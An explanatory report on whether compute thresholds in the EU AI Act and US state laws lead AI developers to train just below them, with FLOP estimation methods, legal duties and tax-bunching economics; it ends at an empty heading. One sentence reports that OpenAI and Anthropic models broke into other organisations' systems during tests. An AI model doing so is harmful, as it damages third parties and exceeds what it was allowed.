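# Do compute thresholds lead AI developers to train just below them?

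## What is a compute threshold, and what would bunching below it look like?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. EU regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) poses systemic risk if its training took more than that. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any risks it finds. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but the figure remains in state law.

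A compute threshold gives a developer near it a reason to stay below it. Where a tax bill jumps at a certain income, more people than expected have incomes just below that level, which economists call bunching. It is harder to establish whether AI developers bunch below compute thresholds, partly because few of them publish how much computation they used.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024)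 gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need about a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

For a language model there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments it trains on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, derive it like this:

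- To predict a token, the model makes a "forward pass", which costs about two operations per parameter, or 2N.
- To work out how each parameter should change, it makes a "backward pass", which costs about twice as much, or 4N.
- That comes to 6N per token, so the whole run costs about 6 × N × D.

The formula fits "dense" models best, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a dense Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the paper's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent higher. Erben and colleagues found a similar gap for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 against 4.06 × 10^25. Among other things, the formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which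 grows with the length of the text. The European Commission's guidelines seem to use the same formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports their example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is what 6ND gives.

Apertus would have crossed 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comes much closer to that threshold. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and N counts only these active parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion gives about 9.7 × 10^24, three percent below the EU threshold.

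The figure is calculated from published numbers and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to reproduce their skills. A correction as large as the one for Apertus would alone raise the total to about 10.4 × 10^24, which is above 10^25. We therefore can't tell from this rough estimate which side of 10^25 the model falls on, and the estimate is not evidence of why DeepSeek chose that size.

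Other methods have the same problem to varying degrees. A developer can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they achieved, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models. Erben and colleagues report that this hardware method and the parameter method agree to within a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, but they stress that both give approximations. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's guidelines allow a 30 percent margin of error. With that margin, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 is compatible with a true figure of nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

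### Why regulators count compute

The case for basing thresholds on compute rests on scaling laws. By training models of many different sizes, researchers found that a model's loss (its error when it predicts text it has not seen) falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, with parameters and data growing alongside. The curve flattens, so a developer has to keep multiplying compute to get the same proportional improvement, which is why people in the field talk in powers of ten. A developer near a threshold therefore gives up very little improvement by cutting the last five percent of a run, but much more by forgoing a run five times larger.

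Lower loss generally goes with greater capability, meaning the ability to do useful or dangerous things, but this relationship is less smooth than the one between compute and loss. During the development of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, small versions scored near zero on an arithmetic test. Performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. Whatever the cause, compute predicts a model's average performance better than it predicts whether the model can do a particular task.

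Regulators would presumably rather measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance from its plans. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins whether it will cross the threshold. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They assume a rental price they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and everything other than the main run.

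Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. For a given method of training, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so, on average, a less risky one. The dispute about bunching centres on this argument, because developers who train less to stay under the threshold give up less capability than it implies if they can recover some of it another way. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods arrive gradually and for everyone, so using them is ordinary progress rather than evasion. That may be right about intent, but it leaves open how capable a model just under a fixed threshold will be a few years later.

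They call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk, good for an initial filter and little more, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. Erben and colleagues note that developers now get more out of a model after pre-training, and also by spending inference compute, the computation used when a finished model runs, on longer reasoning. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the Commission, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities can be reached with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time.

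The measure's main strength also creates another drawback. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, they can aim for a specific amount. Someone who wants a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP can get close to it by choosing how many tokens to train on, which is more control than most taxpayers have over their income.

### Notches, kinks and bunching

How strongly a threshold pushes people to stay below it depends on what changes there. *Bunching*, a review of the economics by Kleven (2016), distinguishes kinks, where the tax rate changes, from notches, where the total tax jumps. Suppose a country taxes income at 20 percent up to 50,000 and at 40 percent above that. This is a kink, and a worker whose income rises from 50,000 to 50,100 pays 40 of the extra 100 in tax and keeps 60. If everyone who earns more than 50,000 also owes a flat charge of 1,000, the threshold becomes a notch, and the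 same raise leaves the worker 940 poorer.

A notch therefore creates a range just above the line that people have no good reason to choose. In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, a study of taxpayers in Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem (2013) point out that this range would be empty if everyone could adjust freely. Some people stay in it anyway because of what economists call frictions: they have not noticed the rule or cannot easily change what they earn.

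A compute threshold looks like a notch because all the duties begin at once. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP triggers the same duties as one trained with 5 × 10^25. The size of the notch depends on how much those duties burden the developer, and a small notch may not change any developer's behavior.

An invented example shows what bunching would look like. Imagine that without any rule developers would plan ten training runs in every interval of 10^24 FLOP: ten between 8 and 9 × 10^24, ten between 9 and 10, ten between 10 and 11, and so on. This smooth spread is the counterfactual distribution, the one that would exist if the threshold did not. Now a rule takes effect at 10 × 10^24. Of the ten developers who would have landed just above, nine trim their runs. Six of the ten in the next interval do so too, and three of the ten after that; further up, the sacrifice is too large and nobody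 moves. The interval just under the threshold now holds 28 runs, and the three intervals above it hold one, four and seven. The 18 extra runs in the pile are the bunching, and they match the 18 that have gone missing from the gap. (If some developers cancelled their runs outright, the gap would be larger than the pile.)

Researchers can't observe the counterfactual distribution, so they estimate it, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the data on both sides of the threshold, excluding the region close to it, and extending the curve across that region. This works well with a whole country's tax records, but there is far less data on AI models. As late as April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* of "tens of models" that would pass the EU threshold in the coming months. The distribution also keeps shifting, since the compute used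 to train leading models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. And with errors of 30 percent or more in the compute estimates, a narrow cluster of models just below the threshold would appear spread across it, filling in the gap just above.

### Other reasons to land just under the line

Even an accurate figure just below 10^25 has several possible explanations. The developer may have trained less because of the rule, which is the behaviour in question, or because it ran out of money, chips or good data. Because compute costs money at every scale, some runs will also end near 10^25 by chance. But costs cannot easily produce a cluster of runs just below the line with a gap right above it, because one more operation costs the same on both sides. Timing also helps separate the explanations, since there would be no reason for a cluster caused by budgets to appear when the law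 did, or to move if lawmakers moved the threshold.

Under-reporting complicates the picture because it creates the same bunching in the data without any change in training. A developer can under-report without lying, by picking the estimation method that gives the lower number or by defining counted compute, the part of the computation that a given rule adds up, narrowly. Erben and colleagues note that if regulators counted only the largest of several models that a developer merges into one, the developer could hide operations by combining many models of nearly the same size. They know of no evidence that this has become common. To catch false figures, they suggest requiring both estimation methods and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The second check would also flag an honest developer with better training methods.

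### Latent capability and overhang

Do developers keep their training compute below the thresholds because of the rules? If so, does this leave unrealized capability that would emerge later?

The second question is about latent capability, meaning capability that a developer could reach with the resources or methods it already has but has not realised. For example, a developer might have the chips, data and money for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP but train at 9.5 × 10^24 to avoid the EU duties. The extra capability that the larger run would have produced is latent. More training is only one way to realise it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute produces, also rises. One estimate for language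 models is that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

An overhang is the stock of unused resources or methods that would allow a fast rise in capability once a constraint is removed. In the example, the idle chips and unread data are an overhang that repealing the threshold would release. The overhang is smaller if the developer has put the chips to other uses, though it could perhaps switch them back. A developer that trained past the threshold and reported a lower figure has no overhang, because it held nothing back. Neither does one that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 because it could not afford more, since it would gain nothing from a repeal.

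## What do the EU and US rules require above their thresholds, and which computation counts?

EU law divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Every provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, has a basic set of duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. The European Commission uses compute to help classify models. It will usually treat a model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, and it presumes systemic risk above 10^25. The US rules use a threshold of 10^26.

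### The lower tier

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no compute threshold for the term. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

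The Commission's draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 because the examples it had found below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover. It based the final figure on eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

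A model's capabilities can override the 10^23 FLOP threshold in either direction. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it competently handles a wide range of tasks. A developer therefore could not avoid the label by stopping at 9 × 10^22 FLOP if the model were a good all-round chatbot.

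Articles 53 and 54 contain the duties for this tier. The provider must:

- write technical documentation and show it to regulators on request,
- give companies that build on the model the information they need,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law,
- publish a summary of the training content, and
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Providers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence, with its parameters public, need only the copyright policy and the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP therefore takes on both the systemic-risk duties and the documentation duties it was exempt from. The notch is larger for it than for a developer that sells access to its model, which already had the documentation duties.

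### What happens at 10^25

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives that figure and still links to the guidelines. A package of amendments entered into force that day, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. Whether it should raise the figure is in dispute.

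A provider must estimate its model's total compute before the main training run starts. If it expects to exceed 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it must track the compute during training and for as long as the model remains in use. If the total later reaches the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the same two-week deadline applies.

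The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof, and the European Commission advises it to submit benchmark results or forecasts, along with details such as the model's architecture and data. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

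This right of rebuttal matters most to providers of models just above the threshold. Which models count as "the most advanced" changes over time, and the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds 10^25. Since leading developers passed that figure years ago, the provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 can plausibly argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission regularly accepted such arguments, these providers would only have to notify it and comply for a period, and the notch would shrink. However, the Act reserves this route for exceptional cases, so a developer planning a training run can't count on it.

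The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. Designation is most likely for a developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^24 and gets an unusually capable or popular model, so that developer may not benefit from stopping short.

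The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). Neither a list nor any designation appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell how readily the Commission designates models below the threshold or how often it accepts rebuttals from providers above it.

### The added duties and the fines

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over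 the AI.

Providers must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is on the market, so crossing 10^25 brings continuing costs as well as initial ones. They can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. Those that choose another way must explain how their measures meet the law, and the European Commission warns them to expect more requests for information. The cost of compliance depends on the developer and on what it already does voluntarily.

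A developer can also avoid the duties without reducing its training compute if it keeps the model out of the EU and clearly rules out distribution and use there, including in other companies' products. Using the model only internally is not always enough, because the Commission regards a model as on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The rules arrived in stages:

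- 1 August 2024: the AI Act entered into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to newly released models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models released before August 2025 must comply.

These stages make bunching harder to identify by its timing. A cautious developer might have planned around 10^25 as early as 2024, while another might have ignored the threshold until it could be fined. Any response to the law could therefore be spread over two years or more, a period when training runs were also growing quickly.

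The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, more than twice the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate it would cost to rent the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, demand changes, or require the provider to recall it from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

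The AI Office, which supervises these providers for the Commission, sent its first such requests within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably when the requests went out, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU. The later date fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about the matter on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

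One set of questions covered safety and security, including evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

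These requests are evidence that the AI Office is using its powers, but not that it is checking compute figures, because the subjects the Commission described to the press were safety and copyright. The office could check these figures by demanding documents, and an employee could report a false estimate through its whistleblower channel.

### Which computation counts in the EU

For the 10^23 indicator, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. The 10^25 threshold applies to a broader total, which the Act calls the cumulative amount of computation. The European Commission says providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training and later stages such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training the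 model towards the answers it tries that score well).

It also covers synthetic data, meaning training examples that an AI model wrote. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging several others or starts from an existing model's parameters, it must also count the operations used to train those earlier models. This rule closes the loophole that Erben and colleagues warned about.

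Several kinds of compute stay out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible,
- testing the model without improving it,
- experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something,
- training "parent" models for distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate another, and
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

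An invented developer shows how far apart counted compute and total compute can be:

| Activity | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.8 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 0.4 | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation | 3.0 | No |
| Exploratory experiments | 0.3 | No |
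| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.1 | No |

The developer spends 13.4 × 10^24 operations but counts 9.8 × 10^24, so it stays below the threshold.

The exclusion for distillation keeps small models from crossing 10^25 just because they were distilled from one of the largest models. But it also lets a developer make a small model more capable by using more compute to train the larger one, without counting any of the extra compute toward the small model's total. Similarly, the exclusion for public data would let a developer publish its synthetic data and stop counting the compute used to generate it, although competitors could then use the data too. The Commission notes that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

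DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 0.3 × 10^24 below the threshold. Under these rules, the computation used to train DeepSeek's specialist models doesn't count if they qualify as parent models. The computation used to train the final model on their skills does count, as does any used to generate private data with the specialist models for that training. DeepSeek's published figures don't settle whether these later stages used more than 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

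The total also keeps growing after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP can use only about 5 percent more compute to update it before the systemic-risk duties begin. Developers who want to stay below the threshold and expect to improve their models after release therefore have a reason to stop pre-training well short of it. If they do, bunching in pre-training compute would appear some distance below 10^25 FLOP, perhaps at 7 or 8 × 10^24.

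### How accurate the estimate must be

Providers can choose how to estimate the total, for instance with the 6ND formula or the hardware method. One of the Commission's eight examples used 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 percent of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. An operation counts the same whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

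Providers use their best judgement to decide whether an estimate falls within the 30 percent margin of error, but they must document their assumptions. Because the margin applies to the reported figure, a provider that reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 may have used more than the threshold. A provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 9.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

A developer near the threshold could benefit from this latitude. If the 6ND formula underestimated compute by 7 percent, as it did for Apertus, a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to have used about 9.8 × 10^24. A provider that relied on the formula in good faith would then not have to notify the Commission. Relying on the formula would be harder to defend if the provider also had a more detailed count.

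### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The European Commission considers such a company a provider only if it changes the model significantly, and the indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed these limits at present.

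Under the one-third rule, whether further training takes a developer's total over 10^25 FLOP can depend on who does the training, even if the resulting model is identical. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and someone trains it further with 2 × 10^24. If the original developer does this, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If an independent company does it, the modification uses less than a third of the original compute, so the company does not normally become a provider, and the original developer's total stays at 9 × 10^24. Developers can't exploit this just by hiring a contractor, because work on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The Commission could also still designate the model.

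### The rise and fall of the federal threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The reports had to cover training plans, protection against theft and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

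Both figures were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Under the order, companies had to provide information but did not have to make their models safer or wait for approval, so they had less reason to stay below the threshold than they do under the EU rules.

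In its last week in office, the Biden administration also used 10^26 as a threshold for export controls. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of many models above that threshold. The framework exempted models whose weights were already public. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under Trump announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime.

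No federal reporting duty at 10^26 has taken the order's place. A developer that crosses the figure today has to look to state law.

### 10^26 in state law

California's legislature passed the first state bill to use the threshold, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

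The cost test would have raised the effective threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, a developer would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that number would have risen as chips became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His objections included its focus on the largest and most expensive models, since he argued that smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous.

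A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so there is more room for argument about what counts.

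SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information when it releases one and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and assess the risks of using its models internally. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

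A start-up with revenue of $50 million therefore has little reason to avoid crossing 10^26 in California. A large company has more reason to avoid crossing it the first time. After that, it needs a framework anyway, so keeping its next model at 9.5 × 10^25 would mainly spare it the reporting for that model. Under the EU rules, by contrast, each new model can require its own evaluations and risk assessments, whatever the provider's revenue.

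New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers based on their compute spending, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That would have closed part of the gap left by the EU's exclusion of parent models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier-AI bill, SB 315.

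The table below sets out the thresholds, including those that never took effect or no longer apply.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Model or developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Model | Non-binding indicator; duties enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
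| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Model | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | Modifier becomes a provider | Modified model | Non-binding indicator |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Model | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
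| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Export licence for non-public weights | Model | Rescission announced 13 May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, limits on release | Model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Release and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | Both | In force since 1 January 2026 |
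| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Risk framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Both | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

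## How do taxpayers and firms behave at thresholds?

Taxpayers, employers, car makers and banks have faced legal thresholds for much longer than AI developers, and their responses are far better documented. Many stop just short of a threshold, but many do not, and some change only what they declare. These findings apply to training runs only by analogy, so it matters how economists measured the response and what made it strong or weak.

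### Measuring the response

To measure bunching, researchers compare the actual number of people near the threshold with the number the smooth curve predicts. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of their study of Pakistani taxpayers, Kleven and Waseem (2012) count the people in each 100-rupee income bin and subtract the number the curve predicts. This gives the number of extra people below the threshold and the number missing above it. They have to judge how wide a range around the threshold to exclude when fitting the curve, and how flexible to make the curve, so they also test other choices.

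Governments tend to put thresholds at round numbers, and people tend to report round numbers anyway. Almost 60 percent of self-employed Pakistanis declared their income in even thousands, so some of those who declared exactly 300,000 rupees would have done so even if the tax did not change there. Kleven and Waseem correct for this using the clusters at similar round numbers where the tax does not change, such as 250,000. AI developers like round numbers too, but a round number of tokens, such as the 15 trillion used for Apertus, rarely gives a round number of operations.

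The size of the excess can then be used to estimate how far people moved. Suppose the smooth curve predicts 100 taxpayers for every 1,000 of income around a threshold of 50,000, and there are 373 more people at the threshold than predicted. They must have come from just above it. At 100 people per 1,000 of income, 373 people would fill the range from 50,000 to 53,730, so the person who moved furthest would otherwise have earned 53,730. The general formula is B = h × Δz, where B is the excess, h is the predicted number of people per unit of income, and Δz is the furthest distance anyone moved.

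For kinks, Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used bunching to estimate an elasticity, which is the percentage by which people's income changes when the share they keep of any extra income changes by one percent. If the tax rate rises from t₁ to t₂ at an income of z*, the elasticity e is

e = ln(1 + Δz/z*) ÷ ln((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₂))

Suppose the tax rate rises from 20 to 40 percent at an income of 50,000, so that people keep 60 of each extra 100 they earn instead of 80. Then e = ln(1.0746) ÷ ln(1.333), or 0.25.

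A notch needs a different calculation, because people near it compare two separate incomes. Keep the tax rate at 20 percent throughout, but charge everyone above 50,000 an extra 1,000. A person who would otherwise have earned a little more can drop to 50,000 and avoid the charge, or stay above and pay it. The last person to move is indifferent between the two. Kleven and Waseem turn this into an equation, which for a flat charge C and an unchanged tax rate t simplifies to

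r × (1 + C/((1 − t) × z*)) − e/(1 + e) × r^(1 + 1/e) = 1/(1 + e)

Here r is the threshold income divided by what that person would have earned without the notch, z*/(z* + Δz). The first term is the income the person keeps at the threshold plus the charge avoided, and the second is the cost of the effort needed to earn that income. The right-hand side is the net benefit of earning freely above the threshold, before the charge.

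With the same elasticity of 0.25, the solution is r ≈ 0.889, so the charge leads people with incomes of up to about 56,300 to reduce their earnings to the threshold. The person at the top of that range gives up about 5,000 in after-tax earnings, but avoids the 1,000 charge and is spared effort they value at about 4,000. Doubling the tax rate on extra income affected only people with incomes of up to 53,730 in this way. A fairly small notch can therefore produce more bunching than a large kink.

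Economists call the range just above a notch the dominated region, because nobody has a good reason to choose it. Its width is the charge divided by the share of income people keep after tax, here 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250. A person who earns 51,250 keeps 40,000 after the tax and the charge, the same as a person who earns 50,000.

Kleven and Waseem use the people who stay in the dominated region to measure frictions. If the smooth curve predicts 100 people there and 60 remain, then 60 percent stayed even though it plainly hurt them, and the excess below the threshold comes from the other 40 percent. If everyone had noticed the rule and could adjust, that excess would be two and a half times as large. This estimate is probably still too low, because people further above the threshold gain less by moving, so smaller obstacles are enough to stop them. For an upper estimate, Kleven and Waseem find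 the income where the real counts rejoin the smooth curve, and assume that frictions held back everyone who remains between the threshold and that income.

### Taxpayers in the United States and Pakistan

Theory predicts that taxpayers will bunch at every kink in an income tax, but American taxpayers bunched at very few. In the first version of his paper, Saez (1999) examined about 100,000 tax returns a year from 1979 to 1994 and found clear bunching only at the income where people begin to owe tax. Under the schedule that followed the 1986 tax reform, the marginal rate rose from 0 to 15 percent at that income and from 15 to 28 percent at a higher one. He found no bunching at the second kink, even in 1994.

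The share of an extra dollar that people kept fell by 15 percent at the first kink and by 15.3 percent (from 85 to 72 cents) at the second, so the size of the incentive can't explain the difference. Saez suggests that middle earners may respond less to tax or have less control over their income, or that people see the point where tax begins differently from other kinks.

The published version also examines the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for people with low earnings. Saez found clear bunching at the credit's first kink, but only among the self-employed, and a simple model of tax evasion could explain it.

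Pakistan's notches had a much stronger effect. Kleven and Waseem had the returns of everyone who filed personal income tax there from 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Each tax bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, not only the part above the threshold. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so a person who crossed that line immediately owed about 7,500 rupees more. The self-employed bunched sharply below every notch Kleven and Waseem examined in detail, and wage earners also bunched, but less.

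Even so, among people who should have left the dominated regions, 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed and about 90 percent of wage earners stayed. By the calculation above, bunching without frictions would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners.

After correcting for frictions, Kleven and Waseem estimate elasticities of only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed, and less for wage earners. Many of these taxpayers still bunched below a notch, even though they were not especially sensitive to tax. If AI developers are equally reluctant to change their plans, a compute threshold could still produce bunching, provided the duties above it are burdensome enough.

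### The critique of bunching estimates

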